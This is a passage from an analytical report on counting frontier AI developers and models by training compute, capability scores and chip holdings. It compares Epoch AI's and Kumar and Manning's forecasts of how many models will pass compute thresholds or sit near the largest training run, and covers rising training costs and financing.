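The same comparison covers models up to December 2025 and adds Alibaba to the developers above 10^25 FLOP. Its Qwen3-Max has an estimate of 1.5×10^25 FLOP, which Epoch labels speculative. On Epoch's published figures, that makes thirteen developers with at least one model above that threshold, if Inflection still counts.

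Four of the thirteen are Chinese: Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai). DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not among them. The DeepSeek models with compute estimates used between 3.4×10^24 and 4.0×10^24 FLOP, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used about 4.2×10^24; all are open-weight. A regulator that watched only developers above 10^25 FLOP would therefore have missed both companies, which regularly publish strong models.

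Few developers outside the US and China qualify. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch's database to count 95 notable models in 2025, including 50 from the US, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one from France. A model can count as notable because, for example, it set a record on a test or many papers cite it, so a notable model can be far below the frontier in compute. LG AI Research made four of the five Korean models, but no Korean developer is on Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Mistral is the only European developer on that list, and its Mistral Medium 3 of May 2025 has no compute estimate. The only Gulf developer on the list is Aramco, the Saudi oil company, based on a single rough estimate 10% above that threshold.

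The AI Index also charts twenty organisations that produced notable models in 2025. Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Mistral are missing from the chart. Their absence suggests that some of the twelve have stopped competing at the top, but this evidence is weak because the chart may not have had room for every organisation with only one notable model.

The frontier-relative count is less reliable. Epoch has lowered its estimate for xAI's Grok-3 to 3.5×10^26 FLOP. Had it used that figure in mid-2025, the factor-of-ten cutoff would have been 3.5×10^25, and Zhipu would have qualified as a sixth developer. Epoch's largest estimate is now 5.0×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, released in July 2025, which puts the cutoff at 5.0×10^25. OpenAI qualifies through GPT-5, at 6.6×10^25, Meta qualifies on the old figure for Behemoth, and Google is exactly at the cutoff.

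Anthropic no longer qualifies. The newer data no longer have a figure for Claude Opus 4, and the highest estimate for any of Anthropic's 2025 models is 3.3×10^25, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released two larger flagships later that year, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, so the rule excludes it only because of the missing estimate. Missing estimates also leave xAI as the only developer with a published estimate above 10^26, though the true number of developers above that level is almost certainly higher. Even the conservative scenario in Epoch's 2025 projections had about ten models above 10^26 by 2027.

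The leading closed models of 2026 have no published compute estimates, and neither do Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from late 2025. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of their most demanding models, so the comparison between US and Chinese compute cannot be fully substantiated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

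Grok 4 is very unlikely to be the largest training run to date. If frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year from July 2025, it passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of that year and reached nearly 4×10^27 by October 2026. The factor-of-ten cutoff would then be close to 4×10^26, above every estimate in the table except the original one for Grok-3. It would also have passed California's line of 10^26 already, making California's the looser of the two. Public data cannot confirm any of this.

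### Counting by capability

Test scores are public even when compute is secret, so it is easier to count developers by how far their best models trail the most capable one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. At the end of 2025, Google led with Gemini 3 Pro at 154, followed by OpenAI at 152, Anthropic at 150 and xAI at 147. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek each had a model at about 145.

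The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI's trends dashboard, so a six-month lag is about seven points. Only the four US companies were that close to Gemini 3 Pro. A one-year cutoff, or about 14 points, adds the three Chinese developers, for a total of at least seven. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months, so a six-month cutoff will usually exclude all Chinese companies, while a one-year cutoff will usually include several.

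The intervals around the scores are several points wide, and xAI makes the six-month cutoff by less than half a point. Still, this count includes DeepSeek and Moonshot, and both compute thresholds miss them.

### Counting chips instead

Another way to work around the missing figures is to look at who has the hardware for a large training run. Epoch AI estimates the computing capacity that five US developers owned or rented at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

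| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The largest median is 2.8 times the smallest. The ratio would be 4.6 if Google DeepMind were at the top of its interval and SpaceXAI at the bottom. The five developers are much closer in hardware than their published training runs suggest.

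The developers also rank differently by training run than by chip fleet. xAI has the largest known training run but the smallest of the five fleets. It may have used an unusually large share of its chips on one model, or its rivals may have done larger runs that no outsider has been able to estimate.

The evidence behind the table varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a similar result, 1.64 million. The figure for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had reasons to distort that number, and Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's,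 a lower share than the power figures suggest. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres in Memphis.

An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a training run of 10^26 FLOP achieves 30% of that peak and lasts 90 days, it needs about 22,000 H100-equivalents, or 43,000 if it uses 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast. Even the larger number is 7% of SpaceXAI's fleet. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so many organisations that have never trained at 10^26 FLOP could probably obtain enough hardware.

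A run of 10^27 FLOP needs ten times as many chips, between 217,000 and 433,000. Each of the five had that many in total, but they also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving users. With the same split, SpaceXAI would have had about 308,000 chips for research, enough for a 10^27 run in 8-bit arithmetic but not in 16-bit. Such a run would displace most of the company's other research, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* suggests that developers don't normally devote most of their research compute to one run. A developer's total chip count therefore gives an upper limit on the size of run it could train, and the run it would choose may be several times smaller.

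These are the same five companies that were within a factor of ten of Grok-3 in mid-2025, but the two lists agree partly because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) leaves out other candidates. It covers only US developers so far, because Epoch knows the American industry better, though Epoch considers that the leading Chinese laboratories belong in such a dataset in principle. It also omits Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch doesn't know how large their own frontier projects are and thinks they could have a lot of compute.

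The table is also going out of date quickly. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, now has more than twice the capacity that the company's whole fleet had at the end of 2025, though SpaceXAI rents part of it to Anthropic.

The one useful comparison for China comes from Epoch AI, which reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so neither would pass a factor-of-ten test based on spending. Both are small next to Alibaba and ByteDance, which have other large businesses to pay for chips. In 2025 Epoch named ByteDance as one of the seven developers with enough hardware for very large runs, and ByteDance is the most likely Chinese addition to the five.

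## Why does the count above a fixed threshold rise while the count near the frontier stays level?

Two forecasts published in spring 2025 estimate how many AI models will pass various compute thresholds. Both show the number above any fixed threshold growing faster each year, but they differ on how many models will be near the frontier, here the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning forecast a steady 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of it, while Epoch AI gives a range of 3 to 56 a year by 2030. Growth in training compute makes the rising count hard to avoid, but the level count depends on an assumption about how much of the world's training compute goes into the largest run.

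Both forecasts count models, and one developer can release several.

### How Kumar and Manning built their forecast

Kumar and Manning start with all the compute that AI developers use, for training and everything else. From 2017 to 2023, the training compute in Epoch's database of notable models grew 6.3-fold a year. In Romeo Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, total AI compute grows 3.4-fold a year. Dean expects the world's stock of AI computing capacity to grow 2.25-fold a year, through more and better chips, and the share that AI developers use to grow 1.5-fold. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, a choice they call subjective, and get a median of 4.1-fold growth a year.

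They then allocate 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, to training models that developers release. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users. Training compute grows about 4.1-fold in most years but only about 3.1-fold in 2027, because the training share drops that year.

The size of the largest run is the year's total training compute multiplied by the largest-model share. GPT-3 used 46% of the year's training compute in 2020, and Google's Minerva 540B used 15% in 2022. For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning draw the share at random between 5% and 50%, with lower values more likely, so the median is about 16%. If developers spend 10^27 FLOP on training in a year, a 16% share makes the largest run 1.6×10^26 FLOP.

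The last step divides the compute among models of different sizes. In each year from 2017 to 2023, the models in one size band received roughly ten times as much compute in total as those in the band a factor of ten below. Kumar and Manning let this ratio vary between about 8 and 12.6. When it is ten, models within a factor of ten of the largest run receive 90% of all training compute, the next band 9%, and the one after that 0.9%. The simulation draws models of random size in each band until they use up the band's compute. It runs 1,000 times, and the table gives the medians with 90% intervals in brackets.

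| Models | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Total above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 31 (23–39) | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

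The counts above fixed thresholds are running totals, so they would rise even if developers released the same number of large models every year. The frontier-relative count covers a single year's releases, so the fair comparison is with the number of models added above 10^25 each year. Those additions are 22, 32, 40 and 48 for 2025 to 2028, so they still more than double while the number near the frontier hardly changes.

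### An even spread of models gives both results

Suppose developers release 15 new models a year in every order of magnitude below the frontier, so 15 fall between a tenth of the largest run and the largest run, another 15 between a hundredth and a tenth, and so on. Suppose also that the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude.

The number of new models within a factor of ten of the frontier is then 15 every year. The frontier rises by 0.61 orders of magnitude a year, so the range between it and a fixed threshold widens by the same amount. At 15 new models per order of magnitude, about nine more new models exceed the threshold each year than the year before.

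To compare this with the forecast, we need to know how far above 10^25 FLOP the frontier was at the start. The 22 additions in 2025 imply a distance of 22/15, or 1.47, orders of magnitude, which puts the frontier at about 2.9×10^26 FLOP, somewhat below Epoch's estimates for Grok-3. The rest of the table follows from the two assumptions.

| Year | Distance from 10^25 to the frontier (orders of magnitude) | New above 10^25: even spread | New above 10^25: forecast | New above 10^26: even spread | New above 10^26: forecast |
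|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 | 7 | 7 |
| 2026 | 2.08 | 31 | 32 | 16 | 17 |
| 2027 | 2.69 | 40 | 40 | 25 | 23 |
| 2028 | 3.30 | 49 | 48 | 34 | 34 |

The forecast columns are differences between median totals, which don't necessarily equal the median number of additions, but the match is very close. The largest error is two models, in 2027, when the lower training share slows the frontier's growth to about 0.49 orders of magnitude. The even spread also implies 7 or 8 new models a year within half an order of magnitude of the frontier, and 22 or 23 within one and a half. Kumar and Manning report medians of 6 to 8 and 20 to 24.

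The number of models added each year rises by a roughly constant amount, so the total grows roughly with the square of time, faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. The median total above 10^25 nearly doubles in 2025 but grows by only 41% in 2028, even though 2028 adds more than twice as many models as 2025.

The same picture gives the number of models near the frontier at any one time, including those released in earlier years. A model released at the top takes about 1.6 years to fall a factor of ten behind, and one released near the cutoff drops below it almost at once. Models stay near the frontier for about 0.8 years on average, so with 15 releases a year, about 12 are there at any time. With the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models, there would be about 11. Faster growth at the top shrinks the group near the frontier even when developers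 release the same number of models.

### Is the level count a finding?

The even spread comes from the way Kumar and Manning divide compute. In their example, 90% of 10^30 FLOP of training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest run takes 5% of the total, a typical model in this top band uses about 1.6×10^28 FLOP, and the band has enough compute for 56 of them. If the largest run takes 50%, the typical model uses ten times as much compute, and the band has enough for only five. The next band down has a tenth of the compute and its models each use a tenth as much, so it holds the same number of models.

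A slightly more exact calculation gives a general rule. Let T be the year's training compute, M the compute of the largest run, and L = M/T the largest-model share. When the ratio between bands is exactly ten, the compute spent on all models up to size m is T × m/M. Models between m and m + dm therefore receive T × dm/M. Each of them costs m, so their number is (T/M) × dm/m, which is the same as (1/L) × dm/m. Adding these up from M/10 to M gives

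N = ln(10)/L ≈ 2.3/L

for the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run. At the median share of about 16%, N is between 14 and 15, almost exactly the forecast. Total training compute has dropped out of the formula. It makes no difference to N whether that total grows threefold a year or tenfold, as long as the largest run takes the same share of it.

Kumar and Manning draw the share from the same range in every year from 2025 to 2028, so the median count near the frontier can't trend up or down. Its stability therefore isn't independent evidence that the frontier will stay concentrated. If the median share instead fell from 16% to 8% by 2028, the count would double to about 29, and if the share rose to 32%, the count would fall to about 7.

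They favour low shares because they expect more developers to train at the largest scales. That growth ought to lower the share year after year rather than leave it stable, but their simulation lowers it only once, from a median of 27.5% when they apply the method to past years to 16% for every year from 2025 to 2028.

For 2024, Kumar and Manning's forecast fixed the largest run of the year at the estimate for GPT-4o, 3.8×10^25 FLOP, instead of drawing it as usual. That run was small relative to the total, and the median number of models within a factor of ten of it was 31, about twice the later figure.

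The historical count near the frontier hasn't been level either. According to Kumar and Manning, developers released 7 models within a factor of ten of the frontier in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. The formula is reasonably close for some of these years. It gives 5 models for 2020, based on GPT-3's share of the total, and 15 for 2022, based on Minerva's. For 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra took about 37% of the total, it gives only 6, well short of the actual 11. Part of that gap may be because GPT-4 was the largest model for much of the year, which made the cutoff lower.

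Kumar and Manning's method passes its test on these years because every observed count falls inside its 90% interval. But the intervals are very wide, and for 2021 any count from 5 to 34 would have passed. They also set the ranges for their inputs using data from 2017 to 2023, so the years 2020 to 2023 don't test the method on new data. They call the result considerable evidence for their forecast intervals, which seems too strong, at least for the frontier-relative count.

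The count with the narrowest cutoff, half an order of magnitude below the largest run, was steadier, at 3, 4, 5 and 5 models in the same four years. Most of the variation in the wider count came from models with between a tenth and a third of the largest run's compute, which numbered 15 in 2021 and 6 in 2023. Four years are too few to establish a trend, but the number of models at the very top may have been more stable than the number just below it.

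### What changes when the assumptions change

Kumar and Manning repeated the fixed-threshold forecast with different inputs. These are the totals for the end of 2028:

| Assumption | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10% weight on the faster historical growth rate, instead of 25% | 150 (88–268) | 64 (34–123) |
| 50% weight on it | 195 (115–363) | 101 (58–189) |
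| Largest-model share drawn evenly between 5% and 50% | 137 (88–287) | 68 (39–142) |
| 70% to 90% of compute goes to training | 221 (132–380) | 105 (59–183) |
| Much more compute goes to smaller models | 359 (205–637) | 113 (63–196) |

The number of models added above 10^25 each year keeps growing in every row. The high training shares come from GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI development, and they fit the recent past badly. With these shares, the simulation produces 46 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, while Epoch found 24. Kumar and Manning suggest that GATE may count experiments as training. Their main forecast gives 23 models by the same date, although they had fixed the size of that year's largest run in advance.

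The last row is an attempt to correct for missing data. A model that costs over a million dollars to train counts as notable, so most models near the frontier enter the database, but many smaller ones don't qualify. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. Kumar and Manning correct for this by assigning a larger share of compute to smaller models, so that each band receives only three to five times as much as the one below it.

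This more than doubles the count above 10^25 but raises the count above 10^26 by only 40%. By 2028 the lower threshold is more than three orders of magnitude below the frontier, where the missing models would be. In the middle of the corrected range, each band holds about 2.5 times as many models as the band above it, so the even spread no longer applies. (A milder version of the correction is impossible to assess, because its published table repeats the one for the GATE shares figure for figure, apparently by mistake.)

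The paper doesn't give such alternatives for the frontier-relative count, but they can be calculated from the formula. The growth rate and the training share don't affect N, and the large correction for smaller models lowers it only from 2.30/L to 2.27/L. N depends mainly on the largest-model share. Drawing that share from a uniform distribution between 5% and 50% gives about 8 models a year instead of 15, close to the median of 9 that Kumar and Manning obtained for 2021 to 2023 with the same distribution. This choice, which they made by judgement, cuts the count near the frontier by over 40% but the total above 10^25 by only 17%.

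### Epoch's projection lets the frontier group vary

Epoch AI published its own projection five weeks later. Epoch first estimates the largest training run of each year from how much a developer spends on its hardware, the computing speed each dollar buys, and the length of the run. It then projects how many notable models developers will publish that year and spreads them over sizes following the pattern from 2010 to 2024. Finally, it adjusts the top of this distribution so that a chosen number of models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

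Three of the inputs differ between scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The number of models near the frontier is also an assumption here, but an explicit one. The median scenario extends the 11% yearly growth in that number since 2010, a trend that Epoch AI calls weak. The conservative scenario uses the historical median, which is three. The aggressive scenario puts 18% of all notable models near the frontier, a figure chosen mainly to match an earlier forecast by Epoch's staff.

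The aggressive scenario would also be physically hard to achieve. Training its models would take about 700 gigawatts of power in 2030, while estimates of global AI data centre demand that year centre on about 100 gigawatts. An earlier draft put the largest cluster at $2 trillion, but Epoch AI halved that figure after checking how much power it implied. Epoch AI considers the final version plausible but unlikely.

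In the conservative scenario, spending levels off and only three models a year are near the frontier, but the total above 10^26 still reaches 61. The number of models above a fixed threshold should therefore grow whether the frontier is crowded or nearly empty, so we can't use that growth alone to tell which it is.

The sensitivity analysis shows the same pattern more precisely because it changes one input at a time. In the first years of the projection, the number of models near the frontier has a large effect on the count above 10^26, since most models that size are at the frontier. By 2030 the effect is small because the frontier has moved far beyond 10^26 and most models above that threshold are well behind it. The total number of models and the shape of the size distribution then matter much more. Epoch AI found that the shapes for 2010 and 2017 differ enough to change the predicted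 counts by up to a factor of two. Hardware efficiency and the length of training runs have little effect on the counts.

The median projection also rises faster than Kumar and Manning's. It has about 10 models above 10^26 at the start of 2026, 30 a year later and 80 at the start of 2028, while Kumar and Manning's reaches 81 only at the end of 2028. One reason is that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year in Epoch's projection. Another is that few of its models are near the top of the distribution and many more are in the middle, so the yearly additions grow as the middle rises past 10^26. The additions can't keep growing this way indefinitely, because they can't exceed the number of notable models published in a year, which Epoch AI projects to grow by only 18% a year.

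The forecasts differ mainly in the share of training compute they expect the largest model to use. They imply a similar relationship between that share and the number of models near the frontier. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run uses about 20% of all training compute. At that share, the formula from Kumar and Manning's method gives 11 or 12 models within a factor of ten of the largest, and Epoch AI assumes 11 for 2030.

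Epoch AI also tested a simplified version of its method on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would exceed each of four high thresholds in 2024, and was off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5. These errors are reasonable for thresholds that many models cross, but an error of five is large for a threshold that only a few have reached. The test covered only fixed thresholds, so neither forecast has passed an independent test of its count near the frontier.

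### Why Epoch's historical count is lower

Both forecasts use the same database and nearly the same definition of "near the frontier", yet Epoch AI's historical median is 3 models a year and Kumar and Manning's counts for 2020 to 2023 run from 7 to 19. The figures differ mainly because Epoch AI's median covers every year since 2010, including many in which few groups trained large models. Epoch AI notes a rapid increase between 2019 and 2024.

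Epoch AI's long-run trend is also lower. Counting back from 11 models in 2030 at 11% a year gives about 5 for 2023, when Kumar and Manning counted 11. A smooth curve fitted to 15 years of data can easily fall below the actual counts during a recent surge. Two smaller differences in method may also contribute. Epoch AI counts a base model and its further-trained versions as one model, and Kumar and Manning leave out DeepMind's AlphaGo family of game-playing systems, whose unusually large training runs would have raised the cutoff for later models.

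A forecast depends heavily on the period it is based on. Anyone who thinks the years since 2019 are the better guide will expect a larger group near the frontier than Epoch's conservative scenario allows, although the count also fell from 19 to 11 during those years.

### The forecasts against the counts so far

Forecasts and actual counts are easiest to compare for models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI had found 24 by the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025, and its mid-2025 list had 33. Kumar and Manning's forecast interval for the end of 2025 starts at 32, so the count was already inside it by mid-2025. If all 22 models that Epoch couldn't rule out were also above the threshold, the total would have been 55, still within the interval. Nine additions in roughly half a year also fit the median forecast of 22 additions for the whole year fairly well, though some of the nine may be older models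 that Epoch identified late.

The known count of models above 10^26 is low. Kumar and Manning forecast 7 by the end of 2025, with an interval of 3 to 11, and Epoch AI projected about 10. Epoch's mid-2025 list and its newer data together include only three models from that year with estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Kumar and Manning also cite an Epoch count of two in April 2025, when Grok-3 was the only one of these three that had been released, so at least one other model had such an estimate for a time. Epoch has since dropped its figure for Claude Opus 4, and if xAI made Grok 4 by further training Grok-3, the two would count as one model in Epoch's projection.

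Some of the shortfall may be real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports in late 2024 that larger initial training runs no longer brought sufficient returns, which disappointment over GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4×10^25 FLOP to train and its successor GPT-5 took 6.6×10^25, so OpenAI apparently didn't scale up much between them. Transformer nevertheless argues that the race to scale up isn't over.

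Missing estimates probably explain at least as much, since the leading closed models of late 2025 have no compute figures. As the leading companies disclose less, the known count above a high threshold falls further below the true count, so a correct forecast can look too high.

The same problem affects the count near the frontier. Epoch's mid-2025 list and its newer data together include seven models from 2025 within a factor of ten of the largest run: the three already named, plus Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth. Seven is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval of 7 to 25 and close to the 6 or 7 that Epoch's median trend implies for 2025. Several models without estimates, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, may well belong in the group. If five or more of them did, the count would be nearer to Kumar and Manning's median of 14, so the data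 can't yet distinguish between the two forecasts.

By the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning expect 77 models above 10^25 FLOP, 24 above 10^26 and 2 above 10^27, with an interval of 0 to 5 for the highest threshold. Epoch AI expects about 30 above 10^26, with 10 and 80 in its outer scenarios. No comparable public count exists for 2026. Grok 4 is still the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, and no model is publicly known to exceed 10^27 FLOP.

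## Will rising costs keep the top exclusive?

If the frontier is defined as the largest training run, a developer stays within a given distance of it only if its compute grows as fast as the leader's. Rising costs therefore shrink the group near the frontier only if they slow the followers' compute growth more than the leader's.

Suppose a follower starts with a fraction r of the leader's compute and multiplies its own by g every year, while the leader multiplies its compute by G. After t years the follower has a fraction r × (g/G)^t of the leader's compute. That fraction reaches a tenth when

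t = ln(10r) / ln(G/g).

A developer that starts with a third of the leader's compute and triples it every year, while the leader quadruples its own, falls more than a factor of ten behind after about 4.2 years. It then no longer meets the frontier-relative definition, even though its own compute has grown about a hundredfold, for example from 10^25 to about 10^27 FLOP per training run.

Small differences in growth rates greatly change how long a follower stays in the top group. The follower drops out after 2.4 years if the leader grows fivefold a year, but stays for nine years if the leader grows fourfold and the follower 3.5-fold.

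Budgets can grow more slowly than compute because chips improve. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a developer can triple its compute in a year by doubling its spending, or quadruple it by spending 2.7 times as much. Cheaper chips don't close the gap between the leader and other developers, because the leader can buy them too.

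### The price of keeping up

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. This amortised cost counts only the part of the chips' working life that a run uses up, so buying the chips costs far more up front. The paper projects that the largest runs will cost over a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Epoch AI also attributed 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to research staff.

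Later estimates of the growth rate are higher. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, put it at about 2.8-fold a year for the largest models, and Epoch AI now gives 3.5-fold. The most recent evidence is thin. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch's database up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive known run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4, or only about twofold a year. But Epoch's largest known run is still Grok 4, from July 2025. If that was also the most expensive, the cost rose tenfold in 28 months, or about 2.7-fold a year, and may appear flat since then only because data is missing.

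A follower can spend less than the leader and still stay within the factor-of-ten band. If the largest run costs $1 billion, a run at the lower edge of the band costs about $100 million, assuming the same price per operation. Many large companies could afford one such run. Five years later, a run at the lower edge would cost about $8 billion if costs grew 2.4-fold a year, and over $50 billion if they grew 3.5-fold.

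The leaders' total compute budgets, which also cover experiments and serving customers, are rising just as steeply. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in 2023. Data centre investment is larger still. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still fall short of demand.

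Few companies behind the frontier have income comparable to that of the leaders. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Every other company dedicated to developing models, including Mistral and the Chinese laboratories, was below $1 billion a year in the latest figures, some of which date from late 2025. Large companies with other businesses are in a better position, since Google and Meta can pay for chips with advertising revenue, and Alibaba and ByteDance also have other sources of cash. Even so, China's six leading AI firms together earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI.

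### Two leaders and the world's chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Its deliberately naive illustration assumes that these rates continue and that two leaders, both growing fourfold a year, start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute. They would double their share in about two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. The starting share is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15–20% at the end of 2025.

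The world total includes the leaders' chips, so if the leaders' compute grows faster than the total, everyone else's must grow more slowly than the total. The table follows Epoch's illustration year by year, with two leaders of equal size. The last column gives the largest number of other developers that could each have a tenth of one leader's compute if they split all the compute the leaders didn't hold.

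| Year | Leaders' combined share | Growth of all other compute that year | Maximum number of others within a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | – | 80 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold | 55 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold | 36 |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold | 22 |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold | 11 |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold | 3 |

The early maximums are far above any plausible number of developers, because most of the remaining chips are used for other work. The limit matters by the fifth year, when at most three other companies could be within a factor of ten of the leaders in total compute, and only if nobody else in the world had any AI chips. The follower that triples its compute every year would by then be growing much faster than the average company outside the top two, so it would have to win chips from the others.

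This would also undermine Kumar and Manning's forecast that the yearly number of new models near the frontier will stay level. If the largest-model share rose in step with the leaders' share of all compute, it would double in about two and a half years, and that number would halve.

These growth rates are uncertain because, as Epoch warns, one or two years of data aren't enough to establish a stable trend. OpenAI's internal forecast for its 2027 power capacity is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12, capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025.

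Growth in world supply may be slowing too. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if that continues, growth in the total stock should settle near the same rate. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year and the two leaders' stock still grew fourfold, their share of the total would rise from 20% to 80% in about three years.

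### Room below the leaders

For now, the leading developers are far from using up the world's supply of compute. In its May analysis, Epoch judged that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Its later estimates for the five fleets add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the world's working stock if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation (a stock of about 16 million), and 51% if they take two (about 12 million). "Less than half" is therefore likely but not certain.

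The rest serves smaller model developers, recommendation systems, and models for video, biology and robotics, among other uses. A new frontier developer could rent some of this capacity. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Renting spares a newcomer the roughly two years it takes to build a gigawatt-scale data centre.

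But the leaders can rent more capacity too, and they can usually pay more. Long-term contracts already cover much of the supply. By May 2026 the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen about 30% during the year, and Epoch considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Such an increase is hardest on a company whose revenue isn't growing.

Borrowing lets some companies spend far beyond their current income. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for a construction programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed about $15.2 billion for five data centres and $34.5 billion for the chips, which a separate company will buy and lease to Anthropic. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth.

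Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, agreed to absorb part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's support, but they charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt, partly because they would be repaid last. A laboratory without a rich supplier's support would probably have to borrow on the worse terms, if it could borrow at all.

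Anthropic's growth is nevertheless good evidence that a follower can gain on the leader. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's fleet grew from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100-equivalents during 2025, a factor of 5.7. OpenAI's grew by a factor of about 4.5 and Google DeepMind's by 3.8, though the figures for DeepMind are very rough. Epoch based Anthropic's 2024 figure on cloud spending and its 2025 figure on power capacity, so part of the jump may come from the change of method. Reported cloud spending also grew faster at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but the difference was smaller, at 2.7-fold compared with 2.4-fold.

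The record for the largest single data centre has also changed hands often. The largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and SpaceXAI, Amazon (for Anthropic), Microsoft and Meta have all held the record. A company can fall behind for a year and catch up by building a new site, if it can still pay for one.

### Who has joined and who has left

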